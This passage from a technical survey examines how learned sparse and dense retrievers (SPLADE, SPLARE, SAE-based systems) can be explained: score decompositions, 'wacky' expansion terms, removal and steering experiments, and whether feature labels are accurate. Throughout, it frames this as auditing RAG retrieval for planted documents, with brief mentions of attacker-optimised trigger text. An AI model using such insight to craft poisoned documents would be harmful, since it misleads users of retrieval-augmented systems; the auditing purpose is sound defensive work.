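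More recent work extends this approach. *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) trains a separate SAE for each layer of a dense retriever to follow what happens inside the model when words are added to a query. In *Xetrieval*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) try to bring out meanings that a document's vector contains only faintly. For each training document, a language model writes a summary, a statement of possible uses, and a set of questions and answers. Small networks then learn to predict the vectors of these texts from the document's own vector. The explanation lists features that are active in both the query and either the document's vector or one of the predicted vectors.

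This makes the explanations more specific but further removed from the calculation that ranked the document. In an example about Karl Marx's theory of profit, Xetrieval lists capitalist employment, surplus value, and income distribution as shared features. Only capitalist employment is active in the SAE code of the passage's own vector. The retriever scored that vector, not the predicted ones. The list alone does not establish that these features affect the original score, so Cai and colleagues test whether they do.

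### Why the shared features do not add up to the dense score

An auditor might hope to multiply each shared feature's activations and add up the products, as with SPLADE's terms. For a dense retriever this doesn't give the score. To see why, write each dense vector as its reconstruction plus a residual r, the part the SAE missed:

x(q) = Dz(q) + b + r(q)

x(d) = Dz(d) + b + r(d)

The dense score is the dot product of the two. Multiplying everything out gives four groups of terms:

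| Part of the score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Shared features | Σᵢ zᵢ(q) · zᵢ(d) |
| Cross-feature terms | Σᵢ≠ⱼ zᵢ(q) · zⱼ(d) · (Dᵢ · Dⱼ) |
| Bias terms | b · Dz(q) + b · Dz(d) + b · b |
| Residual terms | r(q) · x̂(d) + x̂(q) · r(d) + r(q) · r(d) |

The shared-feature formula assumes directions of length 1. If the retriever uses cosine similarity, every term is also divided by the lengths of the two dense vectors.

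A list of shared features covers only the first row. The cross-feature terms arise because the feature directions overlap. For example, suppose one feature is active in the query and a different one in the document, each with an activation of 1, and their directions have a cosine of 0.3. If the bias and residuals are zero, the dense score is 0.3, even though the list of shared features is empty.

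These terms can reverse a ranking. Suppose an employee's query activates "password reset" at 1. Document A activates the same feature at 0.5. Document B activates it at 0.4 and also activates "account security" at 1, and the two features' directions again have a cosine of 0.3. The shared feature alone would rank A first, since it contributes 0.5 to A's score and 0.4 to B's. But the overlap between the two features adds 0.3 to B's score, so the dense retriever ranks B first, 0.7 to 0.5.

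If two texts each have 32 active features, there are 1,024 feature pairs between them. If the texts share five features, 1,019 of those pairs are cross-feature terms. Most of these terms are probably small, and some are negative, but features for related concepts can have similar directions and so produce large terms.

The bias is less of a problem. For a given query, b · b and b · Dz(q) are the same for every document, so they cannot change the ranking. The remaining term, b · Dz(d), raises or lowers a document's score by the same amount for every query. This matters to an auditor because it could help a document rank well regardless of what users ask.

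The named features do not describe the residual, which is the part of an embedding that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In Park and colleagues' experiments, the squared reconstruction error was 19% of the error from always predicting the average vector when 32 features were active, and 11% when 128 were active. An attacker's optimised trigger text may differ greatly from the SAE's training passages, so its residual could be larger, though only an experiment could confirm this.

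Good retrieval with reconstructed vectors doesn't solve the problem. Kang and colleagues measured an MRR of 0.361 with the original BGE vectors, 0.346 with reconstructions from 128 features, and 0.331 with a dot product of the features alone. They take the small losses as evidence that the features are faithful. But reconstruction removes only the residual terms, so the cross-feature and bias terms still affect the ranking. The dot product of the features removes those too, but it could reach a similar average MRR while ranking different documents first, or the same documents for different reasons. Kang and colleagues describe the link between features and retrieval outcomes as correlational.

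Such an explanation is hard to check by arithmetic. In one published example, for the query "which pathogen depends on living cells", SimLM ranked a passage about immune responses near the top and left the correct passage about viruses outside the top 1,000. Park and colleagues attribute the mistake partly to a feature for the immune system, which was active in the query and the wrong passage. Multiplying the listed query and passage activations and adding up the products gives about 29 for the wrong passage and at least 34 for the correct one, so the listed numbers cannot account for the ranking. This doesn't prove the explanation wrong, because the list contains only the strongest features and its values include a weighting that SimLM doesn't use.

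The same example contains two features with identical descriptions, "Definitions of concepts involving multiple components or functions". Feature 4166 is active in the query and feature 8306 in the wrong passage. Someone reading the descriptions would see a match, but they are separate features in the SAE, so any contribution from the pair would be a cross-feature term.

The extra weighting is inverse document frequency (IDF), the logarithm that BM25 uses to favour rare terms. Park and colleagues apply it because the most common features tend to be vague. In a passage about prices in the 1960s, "Definitions and concept distinctions in text" has an activation of 4.94 and "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" has 0.90. After weighting, the values are 0 and 5.80. The weighted list is much easier to read, and a feature active in nearly every passage may do little to distinguish passages.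 But SimLM does not use this weighting in its score, so the weighting makes the explanation more plausible without making it more faithful.

An auditor can get an exact sum by starting from the document's features alone:

score = Σⱼ zⱼ(d) · (x(q) · Dⱼ) + x(q) · b + x(q) · r(d)

Each feature's contribution to the score is its activation in the document multiplied by the dot product of the query vector and the feature's direction. In the password example, Document B's score of 0.7 is the sum of 0.4 from "password reset" and 0.3 from "account security". The bias term is the same for every document. The residual still needs its own line in the breakdown, and if it determines the ranking, the named features have not explained that ranking. Contributions can be negative, and a feature can contribute even when it is inactive in the query.

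### Using the features as the index

The second use ranks documents on the features themselves, which removes the cross-feature, bias and residual terms. The search engine stores each document's active features in an inverted index, as it would store words. A feature then contributes to the score only if it is active in both the query and the document. In the password example, an SAE-based retriever using a plain dot product would rank Document A first, 0.5 to 0.4, and the shared features would account for the whole score.

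Park and colleagues call their version concept-level sparse retrieval (CL-SR). It uses the same SAE on SimLM vectors and adapts BM25:

score(q, d) = Σᵢ idf(i) · f(q, i) · f(d, i)

The sum runs over features active in both texts. The two f terms are based on the features' activations and, like BM25's word-count terms, rise quickly at first and then level off. The document's total activation replaces its length in words. Here the IDF weighting is part of the score, so an explanation that includes it is exact. To keep the index small, the system stores only the strongest features, up to 24 per passage in the efficient version and 65 in the more accurate one. An audit must use these shortened lists.

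SimLM summarises each passage in a single vector, so CL-SR's features cannot be traced to particular words. *Latent Terms* instead applies an SAE to the vector at each token position. Clavié, Lee and colleagues freeze a trained retriever and train an SAE with 32,768 features on its token vectors for educational web pages. They train the SAE only to reconstruct these vectors, and each token activates at most 16 features. The system sums each feature's activations across the text, takes the square root and applies BM25. It discards the decoder after training, so overlaps between the decoder's directions cannot affect the score.

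A plain dot product on the same features retrieves much worse than BM25, because some features are active almost everywhere and BM25 reduces their influence. An auditor therefore has to include the IDF factor and the adjustment for document length when calculating each feature's contribution to the score. Activations can be traced to positions in the text, but the system adds them up, so one contribution may come from many words.

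Some features are also more useful to an auditor than others. Clavié, Lee and colleagues had a language model sort the features into categories and found that about a third are lexical. One, for example, responds to the word "bridge" in any context. Most of the others cover broad topics, such as ancient history or software development. Knowing that a planted document matched a query on "bridge" would narrow the search for its trigger text much more than knowing that it matched on "software development".

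Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, train an SAE for medical search. They keep the dense model frozen and train the SAE on both reconstruction and labelled pairs of queries and relevant documents. The system ranks documents by the cosine similarity between their features and the query's. Feature contributions still add up exactly to the score if each product is divided by the lengths of the two feature vectors. But removing a feature changes the length of the document's vector, and so changes the contributions of all the other features.

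They illustrate their explanations with the query "What is the impact of kidney stones on quality of life?" and two passages. Passage A is highly relevant and ranks first. Passage B is irrelevant and ranks sixth. These are the activations of the four features that do most to separate them:

| Feature | Query | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|---|
| quality of life | 0.581 | 0.514 | 0.317 |
| kidney stones | 0.502 | 0.486 | 0.340 |
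| kidney disease | 0.255 | 0.078 | 0.270 |
| pandemic impact | 0.226 | 0.139 | 0 |

The first two features explain most of Passage A's lead. The fourth also favours it, but neither the query nor the quoted part of the passage mentions a pandemic. The feature may respond to the impact of illness more generally. So even when the arithmetic is exact, an auditor who trusted the feature's name would misunderstand why it favours Passage A.

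Two other systems combine SAE features with SPLADE's training and pooling. Formal and colleagues built SPLARE by replacing the vocabulary head of Llama-3.1-8B with a ready-made SAE that has about 131,000 features. SPLARE applies the SAE's encoder to the vectors at an intermediate layer and doesn't use its decoder. Retrieval training keeps the SAE frozen and adjusts small adapters added to the language model so that it produces vectors that activate useful features. The standard version keeps up to 40 features per query and 400 per document.

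Zong and colleagues train SAE-SPLADE in two stages. They first train an SAE with 65,536 features on a frozen DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They then discard the decoder and train the SAE encoder and the language model together for retrieval. Combining the reconstruction and retrieval objectives in one stage made the results worse. Zong and colleagues think the two objectives conflict, since compression that serves one may remove information needed for the other.

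The trained SAE-SPLADE system often has several features for the same meaning. For example, two respond to cooking methods and four respond to "bank" in the financial sense. If a query activates only one cooking feature and a document activates only the other, these features add nothing to the match score, whereas a dense retriever might have counted the similarity. SAE-SPLADE's explanation is still exact, but the feature names alone would not tell an auditor why two texts about cooking failed to match.

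### Whether names survive fine-tuning

In an SAE-based retriever, an auditor can calculate every contribution exactly, so the remaining question is label accuracy. It is especially difficult when a system changes after someone has named its features. The systems described above differ in what retrieval training changes:

| System | What the SAE reads | What retrieval training changes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
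| CL-SR | One vector per text | Nothing | BM25 variant |
| *Latent Terms* | One vector per token | Nothing | BM25 |
| Bouchacourt and Brison | One vector per text | The SAE | Cosine similarity |
| SPLARE | One vector per token | The language model | Dot product |
| SAE-SPLADE | One vector per token | Both | Dot product |

The descriptions for CL-SR and the medical system come from each finished system, so they are not out of date, though they may be inaccurate. SPLARE reuses descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features. Those descriptions are based on the original Llama model.

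Formal and colleagues write that freezing the SAE preserves the interpretability of its features, and cite Neuronpedia in support. But a frozen SAE is only half of what determines an activation. Before any pooling, feature j responds to a vector h at some position in the text according to

activation = wⱼ · h + cⱼ

where wⱼ and cⱼ are the frozen encoder's weights and constant. If training changes the vector from h to h′ and the feature is active both before and after, its activation changes by wⱼ · (h′ − h). A change in the vector can also switch the feature on or off. Freezing the SAE keeps wⱼ fixed but does nothing to keep h fixed.

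Suppose the encoder weights for a "password reset" feature are (1, 0) and its constant is zero. In the original model, a sentence about bank transfers has the vector (0.1, 0.9) and activates the feature at 0.1. If fine-tuning moves the vector to (0.8, 0.9), the activation rises to 0.8. The SAE hasn't changed, but the feature now responds strongly to bank transfers, so its old name is misleading. The ranking loss doesn't depend on feature names, so it could cause such a shift if the shift helped queries match relevant documents.

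Before retrieval training, Formal and colleagues adapt the model to use the whole text at every position, as they did for the Llama-based SPLADE. This step, like retrieval training, can alter the vectors that the SAE reads. The changes may be small for most features, and starting from a pre-trained SAE may encourage the model to keep using those features in roughly the same way, but this would need testing feature by feature.

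Only some of the features in the published examples clearly fit the query. For a Tamil question about how many Indians died under British rule, the features include mentions of India, colonial powers and military casualties, all of which make sense. For a biology query about receptors called PPAR-RXRs, one of the top features is described as representing QR codes and virtual reality, and it contributes 4.2% of the score, about as much as a feature for receptors. In a cancer example, a feature described as variations of the word "tumble" contributes 3.6%, perhaps because it responds to the fragment "tum" in "tumor".

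These examples cannot show whether fine-tuning changed the features or the names were wrong from the start. Formal and colleagues acknowledge that most of the descriptions were written by language models and may be inaccurate or incomplete. An auditor could separate the two causes by running the same texts through the original and fine-tuned models and checking how well each description predicts its feature's activations in both. If a description predicts activations well in the original model but poorly in the fine-tuned one, the feature's meaning has shifted.

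It is safer to write the descriptions after all training has finished. Zong and colleagues examine SAE-SPLADE this way, running 10,000 passages through the finished system and recording which words occur with each feature. An operator would have to repeat this work whenever the language model or the SAE changed, and record which descriptions belonged to which version. Otherwise an auditor investigating an old incident could calculate the features' contributions correctly but interpret them using descriptions from another version.

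## Removal and steering experiments: whether the displayed features drive the ranking

When a retriever ranks by a plain dot product, deleting one entry from a vector lowers the score by that entry's contribution. This calculation doesn't show whether a retriever relies heavily on terms that make no sense to a reader, or whether an SAE's features influence a dense retriever that ranks documents without them. Researchers have tested these questions by removing terms from SPLADE's queries and by editing the vectors of dense retrievers.

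### Commas, stopwords and arbitrary vocabularies

The name "wacky weights" comes from Mackenzie, Trotman and Lin's *Wacky Weights in Learned Sparse Representations* (2021). They gave SPLADE-v2 the query "androgen receptor define", which its tokeniser splits into four tokens, and got back 25 weighted terms. Some additions were sensible, such as "hormone" at 179 and "definition" at 162 (the search engine stores weights as whole numbers). But the model also added "is" at 70, a comma at 68 and "the" at 56. The comma outweighed the query word "define", which received 59.

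Such additions are common. Mackenzie, Zhuang and Zuccon (2023), in *Exploring the Representation Power of SPLADE Models*, found that SPLADE-v2 added "him" to 35% of 6,980 MS MARCO test queries, "ring" to 29% and "god" to 24%. They suspected that the model was storing ranking signals in these terms. To test whether it could, they retrained SPLADE several times, each time with only a small, unsuitable vocabulary. One version had to represent every query and passage with 150 stopwords, which are very common words such as "is" and "the". Another had to use 150 invented tokens that stood for no word.

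| Vocabulary | MRR@10, MS MARCO | nDCG@10, TREC 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, for comparison | 0.187 | 0.497 |
| 150 stopwords | 0.208 | 0.427 |
| 150 random tokens | 0.234 | 0.516 |
| 150 rarest tokens | 0.240 | 0.476 |
| 150 invented tokens | 0.246 | 0.531 |
| Full SPLADE-v2 vocabulary | 0.355 | 0.669 |

All four restricted models beat BM25 on MS MARCO. On TREC 2019, a smaller set of queries with more thorough relevance judgments, only the random-token and invented-token models beat it, and all four found fewer of the relevant passages in their top 1,000 than BM25 did. Still, ranking training can evidently make almost any token carry information about a text's subject. An auditor of the stopword model would get an exact list of contributions from "the", "who" and "is", but would learn nothing about why a passage matched.

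The ordinary model did not seem to depend on this ability, though. When Mackenzie and colleagues removed the 100 most common expansion terms from its queries, MRR@10 fell only from 0.355 to 0.352. A version trained without stopwords scored 0.357. They concluded that their suspicion was probably wrong, at least for SPLADE-v2.

### A score for wackiness

These studies relied on researchers' judgment, or on simple word lists, to decide which terms were odd. Polyakov and colleagues replaced this with a formula. They call a term wacky if the model adds it to a text and it is unimportant in the documents that the text retrieves. For an expansion term t and an input text x, they retrieve the top documents D for x and calculate

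S(t, x) = (occurrences of t in D / total length of D) · log(N / df)

where N is the number of documents in the whole collection and df is the number that contain t. They average S over all the inputs to which the model added t, rescale these averages to run from 0 to 1, and subtract:

Wackiness(t) = 1 − rescaled average of S(t, x)

Suppose the query is "reset password", the retrieved documents contain 1,000 words in total, and the model has added "login", which occurs 20 times in them and appears in 1% of the collection's documents. With base-10 logarithms, S is 0.02 × 2 = 0.04. If the model has also added "edmund", which occurs in none of the retrieved documents, S for that word is 0. The word "the" might occur 60 times, but nearly every document in the collection contains it, so the logarithm and S are both close to 0. Both irrelevant names and ordinary stopwords therefore count as wacky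 under this score.

For SPLADE-v2, the top of the resulting list is mostly first names and surnames, such as "edmund", "janet", "caleb" and "winkler", along with punctuation. The top entries change with the training data. A version trained on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, had Cyrillic, Hebrew and Arabic characters at the top instead.

### Removing the wackiest terms

Once every vocabulary term had a wackiness score, Polyakov and colleagues deleted the 100 wackiest terms from all query expansions, then the 1,000 wackiest, then the 10,000 wackiest, and measured retrieval each time. Deleting any large group of terms is likely to do some harm, so they compared the results with random deletions of the same number of terms. They repeated the random deletion ten times and treated the mean plus or minus two standard deviations as the range to expect by chance.

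On MS MARCO, which both models were trained on, removing up to 1,000 wacky terms did no more harm than removing random ones. Beyond 1,000, this remained true for SPLADE-v2, but SPLADE-v3, a later version with more elaborate training, was harmed considerably more by losing wacky terms than by losing random ones. Mackenzie and colleagues' earlier finding that wacky terms hardly matter therefore holds for SPLADE-v2, the model on which they obtained it, but not for the more accurate SPLADE-v3.

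SPLADE-v3 lost the most recall at 10 and almost none at 1,000. Polyakov and colleagues think the model uses wacky terms to reorder documents it would have retrieved anyway. This is a problem for an auditor of a RAG system, because the language model receives only the top few documents, and wacky terms affect those ranks most.

They repeated the test on ten collections from BEIR, a benchmark that covers many kinds of search, from scientific claims to financial questions. On nine of them, removing wacky terms did the same harm as removing random ones, or slightly less. It did more harm on Quora, where the task is to find duplicate questions. Polyakov and colleagues suggest that wacky weights mainly reflect overfitting to the training collection. If so, an operator who runs SPLADE on a company's own documents might be able to delete thousands of these terms with little harm to the ranking, though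 the Quora result is a reason to test this on those documents first.

The random comparison matches the number of vocabulary terms deleted, but not how often or how heavily the model uses them. If SPLADE-v3 adds "edmund" to thousands of queries and a typical random term to only a few, deleting "edmund" removes more of the total score. Part of the extra loss could come from this difference in use. The wacky terms would still affect the ranking, but they might be no more valuable per unit of weight than ordinary expansion terms.

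Some wacky terms may be meaningful to the model. In an informal check, Polyakov and colleagues found that names such as "Pedro" could stand for topics related to Latin America. Suppose a query about visas for Peru and a planted page share the term "pedro", which contributes 2 points to the page's score. That figure is correct, since removing the term from the query would lower the score by 2. But an auditor who found nobody called Pedro on the page might dismiss the term as noise, when in fact the page had matched on its region. The explanation as a whole is not faithful because the label is inaccurate, even though the decomposition is exact.

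### Which models use more wacky terms

To compare models, Polyakov and colleagues sort each model's vocabulary from most to least wacky, divide it into equal bins and plot the average score in each bin. The area under this curve, the W-AUC, is higher when a larger share of the vocabulary is wacky. Binning makes vocabularies of different sizes comparable.

| Model | W-AUC | MRR@10, MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
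| BM25 with RM3 | 0.833 | 0.194 |
| SPLADE-v2 with the L1 penalty | 0.934 | 0.338 |
| SPLADE-v3 | 0.947 | 0.403 |
| SPLADE-v2, retrained | 0.953 | 0.342 |
| SPLADE-v2 built on ModernBERT | 0.985 | 0.340 |

RM3 is an older method that expands a query with important words from the documents it first retrieves. The retrained SPLADE-v2, a reproduction, is the baseline for the other v2 models.

The L1 result is the most useful one for anyone building a retriever that will be audited. Replacing the usual FLOPS penalty with L1 lowered the W-AUC from 0.953 to 0.934, while MRR@10 fell only from 0.342 to 0.338, a difference that was not statistically significant. FLOPS lets the model spread signals over thousands of rare names. Polyakov and colleagues think L1 pushes it towards terms that fit the text. The improvement is modest, however, and "edmund", "roland" and "tamara" are still among the L1 model's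 20 wackiest terms.

The two models with the highest W-AUC, built on ModernBERT and DistilRoBERTa, have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens instead of 30,000. Polyakov and colleagues infer that a larger vocabulary gives a model more terms it can use to encode signals unrelated to their meaning. But these models also differ from the baseline in their pretraining and in how they split words. The wackiest terms of the ModernBERT version are mostly single capital letters and word fragments, so capitalisation and tokenisation may explain part of the difference.

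Zong and colleagues suggest another possible origin, the small trained layer that normally prepares BERT's vectors for predicting vocabulary tokens. They suspect that this layer encourages the model to reuse the same entries, and that it may do the same in SPLADE. When they tried placing the SAE after this layer while building SAE-SPLADE, documents had fewer active features, 86 on average instead of 109, yet the overlap between queries and documents rose from 0.67 to 0.72 features per pair. An increase this small is weak evidence for a general explanation.

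### Problems with the measure

A term's wackiness score is based on documents that the model itself retrieved. If SPLADE added "opera" to a query about passwords, with enough weight to bring up pages about opera, the word would be frequent in the results and look sensible. Conversely, a good synonym such as "physician" will look wacky if the query and all the retrieved pages use "doctor" instead. RM3's low score is also close to guaranteed, because RM3 takes its terms from retrieved documents.

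The W-AUC also does not measure how much a ranking depends on wacky terms. SPLADE-v3 and SPLADE-v2 have similar values, but removing these terms causes unusual losses only for SPLADE-v3. SPLADE-v3's W-AUC is also uncertain, at 0.947 ± 0.033, and does not differ significantly from that of the L1 model or the retrained baseline.

For an audit, the most serious gap is on the document side, because an auditor who suspects a planted document will mostly be inspecting documents. Polyakov and colleagues also calculated the curves for document expansions, treating each document as a query and looking at its nearest neighbours, but these curves barely separate the models. The researchers attribute this to MS MARCO, where many passages have few close neighbours on the same subject, so even sensible expansion terms seem unimportant and every model looks wacky.

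The removal experiment has a similar limit because it deletes terms only from query expansions. Suppose a user types "login" and a planted page has been worded so that its expansion includes "login". The experiment would not remove the word because the user typed it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how far a document can rise on terms that don't appear in its text.

### Penalising common terms

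SPLADE's habit of adding "the" and "what" to almost everything also makes searches slow, which gives operators a commercial reason to stop it. Porco, Mehra and colleagues (2025), in *An Alternative to FLOPS Regularization to Effectively Productionize SPLADE-Doc*, found that with the ordinary FLOPS penalty, the most common term was active in 95.8% of documents. They worked with SPLADE-doc. Their alternative, DF-FLOPS, multiplies each term's average weight by a factor uⱼ that depends on xⱼ, the share of documents in which the term is active:

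DF-FLOPS = Σⱼ [ (uⱼ / N) Σₙ wⱼ(dₙ) ]²

uⱼ = 1 / (1 + (xⱼ^(−0.301) − 1)¹⁰)

The constants −0.301 and 10 follow from the chosen settings, which place the threshold at 10% of documents. A term active in 5% of documents has a factor of about 0.02, so the penalty barely affects it. At 10% the factor is 0.5, and at 20% it is 0.99. The training program updates its estimates of the share of documents in which each term is active every 100 steps.

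Porco and colleagues show the effect on a passage about measuring the burden of disease, written for the World Health Organization. Under FLOPS, the passage's heaviest terms are "what" at 6.18 and "is" at 5.5, ahead of "disease" at 3.89 and "burden" at 3.72. SPLADE-doc scores a document by adding up its weights for the words in the query, so for "what is disease burden", "what" and "is" would supply 61% of the score. Under DF-FLOPS, "burden" and "disease" come first and "is" disappears. The model keeps "who" at 2.44, which is right for this passage because "who" is also the organisation's acronym, and a list of banned stopwords would have deleted it.

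Even under FLOPS, a large contribution from "what" does not necessarily determine a document's rank. If nearly every document has the term at a similar weight, it raises all their scores together without changing their order. An auditor should therefore compare a suspicious document's contributions with those of the documents it outranked, as well as looking for the largest contribution.

With DF-FLOPS, the most common term is active in only 8.0% of documents, and MRR@10 on MS MARCO falls from 0.322 to 0.300. The method penalises terms by frequency regardless of meaning, so it would barely penalise a rare but irrelevant name such as "edmund". The burden-of-disease passage also keeps "load" and "weight", synonyms of "burden" in the wrong sense. *Towards Competitive Search Relevance For Inference-Free Learned Sparse Retrievers* (2024) describes a related approach that builds IDF into the ranking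 loss. The loss then pushes rare terms more strongly than common ones, so the ordinary FLOPS penalty can eliminate the common ones more easily.

### Steering a dense retriever

An SAE's features are not part of a dense retriever's scoring formula, so researchers have to intervene on them to see whether they affect the ranking. Kang and colleagues did this by steering. They raised the activation of chosen features, decoded the edited features back into a dense vector, and ran the search again.

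In one experiment, they found each query's most active feature and increased it in the documents known to be relevant. MRR rose steadily with the size of the increase and reached 1.0, meaning a relevant document ranked first for every query. In another, they edited the queries instead, increasing the feature that was most active in the relevant documents. Scores also rose at first but dropped once the increase reached about twice the usual activation, perhaps because the resulting vectors no longer resembled any real query.

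A perfect MRR sounds impressive, but it is partly a consequence of the algebra. Adding an amount a of feature j to a document's vector changes a dot-product score by

a · (x(q) · Dⱼ)

where x(q) is the query's vector and Dⱼ is the feature's direction. If the two point in broadly similar directions, the score rises for as long as a does. Any direction close to the query's would have this effect, whether or not it corresponded to a concept. Kang and colleagues also used the relevance labels to decide which documents to edit, so the experiment is a test of influence and not a method of search.

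Kang and colleagues' case study is more informative about the labels. The query "What is the primary focus of a university education?" could call for documents about careers or about learning. Increasing a feature described as "employment, salary, wages, jobs, bonuses" by 0.5 raised the number of career-related documents in the top five from two to three. Increasing a feature for growth and learning raised the number on that theme from three to five. Both features moved the results in the direction their labels suggest, although the first added only one document. Kang and colleagues warn that manipulating a feature is not guaranteed to have the desired result.

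A successful edit shows that a feature can influence the ranking, but not that a list of features explains the original ranking. In the earlier password example, Document B outranked Document A by 0.7 to 0.5 because B's "account security" feature overlapped with the query's "password reset" feature. Raising "password reset" in A from 0.5 to 0.8 would succeed in putting A first, even though that feature, the only one the query and the documents share, was not the reason B had been ahead. Deleting "account security" from B would show why B had ranked first, since B's score would drop to 0.4, below A's 0.5.

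Deletion therefore suits an audit better than amplification, which can push a feature to levels it never reaches in practice. An auditor can delete a feature without decoding the whole vector, by subtracting its part from the original:

x′(d) = x(d) − zⱼ(d) · Dⱼ

Editing a feature directly in the original embedding leaves the residual unchanged. Decoding an edited set of features discards the residual, so any change in rank could come from the edit or from the missing residual. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to compare the edited reconstruction with an unedited one.

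### Reconstruction as a removal test

Replacing a dense vector with its SAE reconstruction is itself a removal experiment, because it removes everything the features don't capture. If the ranking is preserved, the features and the constant b together contain the information needed to produce it. Park and colleagues tried this on SimLM with SAEs that kept different numbers of active features. They measured the reconstruction error, retrieval quality and the Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

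| Active features | Reconstruction error | MRR@10 | Recall at 1,000 | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0 | 0.411 | 0.986 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.190 | 0.328 | 0.964 | 0.928 |
| 64 | 0.146 | 0.347 | 0.973 | 0.949 |
| 128 | 0.107 | 0.371 | 0.980 | 0.959 |

The first three measures come from MS MARCO and the correlation from TREC 2019. Error is relative to always predicting the average vector.

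With 32 features, recall at 1,000 falls by about 2% but MRR@10 falls by 20%. As with the wacky terms in SPLADE-v3, the loss is mostly near the top of the ranking. Park and colleagues used the 32-feature SAE for their written descriptions, so their explanations come from the version whose residual most affects the ranking. Keeping 128 features shrinks the residual but makes the individual features less distinct.

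The high correlations can hide changes at the top of the ranking. In a list of 1,000 documents, swapping the first with the twentieth lowers a Spearman correlation of 1 by about 0.000004, so a planted document could enter or leave the language model's prompt with no visible effect on this measure. For an audit, it would be better to report how often the reconstruction returns the same top five documents, and to check the reconstruction of the suspicious document itself.

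Reconstruction error is also an imperfect guide to what matters for ranking. When Kang and colleagues added their ranking-aware loss to the reconstruction loss, the MRR of a search on the features alone rose from 0.276 to 0.331. Reconstruction from 128 features lowered their retriever's MRR by about 4% on MS MARCO and 8% on unfamiliar collections from BEIR. An SAE that passes the test on public web passages may therefore miss more of what drives the ranking of a hospital's records or a bank's memos.

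Because of the cross-feature terms, even a perfect reconstruction would not show that a list of shared features explains the score.

### Removal tests on SAE-based retrievers

The closest thing to a removal test on an SAE-based retriever comes from Formal and colleagues, who limited how many features SPLARE stored for each document. Keeping only the strongest 100, instead of up to 400, reduced its average retrieval score on an English benchmark by 2%, compared with more than 6% for the equivalent SPLADE model. An auditor can ignore many of SPLARE's weaker document features and still account for most of its average performance.

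The query's weaker features seem to matter more. In a version of SPLARE trained on many languages, cutting queries from 40 features to 10 and documents from 400 to 100 lowered the English score from 59.3 to 50.1. A short display also omits part of a document's score. In the published example of a Tamil question about deaths under British rule, the ten listed features account for 65% of the score, so an explanation limited to those ten should include a note that 35% is missing.

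These cuts always remove the weakest features, so they cannot show whether the strongest ones have accurate names. Park et al. and Zong et al. also report how their systems perform with different numbers of features. None of the three papers includes in its main text an experiment like the SPLADE one, in which researchers choose features by how odd they seem and compare removing them with removing random features.

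Zong and colleagues report a result that resembles the experiment with invented tokens. They trained one version of SAE-SPLADE without the SAE stage, so its features started as random directions. With eight features per token, it reached an MRR@10 of 0.368, compared with 0.376 for the version that started from a trained SAE. Whether or not the random features acquired clear meanings during retrieval training, good retrieval is weak evidence that the features correspond to concepts a person would recognise.

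For a system such as SPLARE, changing the text would be more useful than removing more entries from the vectors. An auditor could test the "tumble" feature, which was active in the cancer example, by replacing "tumor" with "cancerous growth" and encoding the document again. If the feature disappeared, they would know that it had responded to the spelling of "tumor" and that its name was wrong for this document.

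## Reading tests: whether people and language models understand the features

An auditor who reads "tumble" in an explanation has to trust that someone named the feature correctly. The auditor can check one name by rewriting a document, but an SAE may have tens of thousands of features. Researchers have therefore tested features and their descriptions in bulk by giving reading tasks to people and, more often, to language models.

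### Finding the odd passage out

A feature can only have a good description if the texts that activate it have something in common. To check whether they do, Park and colleagues took the nine MS MARCO passages that most strongly activate a feature and added one random passage that doesn't activate it. The reader had to find the intruder, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time.

GPT-4.1 mini, the language model used as the reader in this test, found the intruder 86% of the time for the SAE with 32 active features, 76% for the one with 128, and 46% for SimLM's own 768 dimensions. The SAE features are clearly more coherent than the raw dimensions, but the 46% score on dimensions that nobody can name suggests that the test is fairly easy. A passage drawn at random from 8.8 million will usually be about something different from the other nine. Passing the test therefore shows that a feature's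 strongest passages resemble each other, but not that a short description can capture the resemblance.

### Recognising a passage from its features

Park and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise a passage from descriptions of its features. The participants were six graduate students in machine learning, none of whom had co-written the paper. Each question showed a target passage and nine random ones, along with the descriptions and IDF-weighted activations of the target's features. Across 600 questions, the students chose correctly 94.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

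One published example shows how they could do so well even when many of the descriptions were poor. The target is a list of health questions about sunburn on the forehead, a swollen foreskin, typhoid and Restylane (a cosmetic filler). Its strongest feature is "Anatomical, medical, and symbolic meanings of forehead", which is enough to distinguish it from passages about volcanoes, pizza and San Jose. But the 21 listed features also include ones about the town of Reston, property foreclosure and llamas. "Reston" begins like "Restylane" and "foreclosure" like "foreskin", so some of these features may respond to word fragments. The students could ignore these odd features, but an auditor can't safely do so, because one of them may be the feature that a suspicious page shares with the query.

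### Predicting which passage ranks higher

In another test, six graduate students saw a query, two passages and the features of all three texts, and predicted which passage SimLM ranked higher. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Passage SimLM ranked higher | Passage SimLM ranked lower | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, in the top 1,000 | Relevant, in the top 1,000 | 0.903 |
| Relevant, in the top 1,000 | Relevant, outside the top 1,000 | 0.938 |
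| Irrelevant, in the top 1,000 | Relevant, outside the top 1,000 | 0.921 |

Each row covers about 200 pairs, too few to show that one kind of pair was easier than another. The bottom row matters most for an audit because SimLM had ranked the wrong passage higher in every pair. A student who simply chose the better answer to the query should have done badly on these pairs. However, Park and colleagues counted every passage except the official answer as irrelevant, so some of the "irrelevant" passages may have looked like good answers.

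They conclude that the explanations help people predict the model more accurately. To establish that, they would need a second group who saw only the query and the passages, but they report no such comparison.

The display also highlighted the features that each passage shared with the query and printed their activations, which gave students a shortcut. In an example about the weather in Jamaica, a passage on October rainfall shares three features with the query, the strongest with an activation of 9.29, while a passage on Montego Bay in April shares only one, with an activation of 3.65. A student could choose the October passage without reading any of the feature descriptions. Repeating the test with the descriptions shuffled among the features would show how much they contributed. If accuracy stayed above 90%, the students must have been relying on the activations or on the passages themselves.

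### What a broad label can tell an auditor

An accurate description of a feature may still be too general to help. *Latent Terms* used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, to sort its features into three types.

| Type | What activates the feature | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | One word, in any context | "bridge"; "normal" | About a third |
| Narrow semantic | Different wordings of one idea | buying and purchasing; football roles | About a tenth |
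| Broad topical | Different words from one field | ancient history; software development | More than half |

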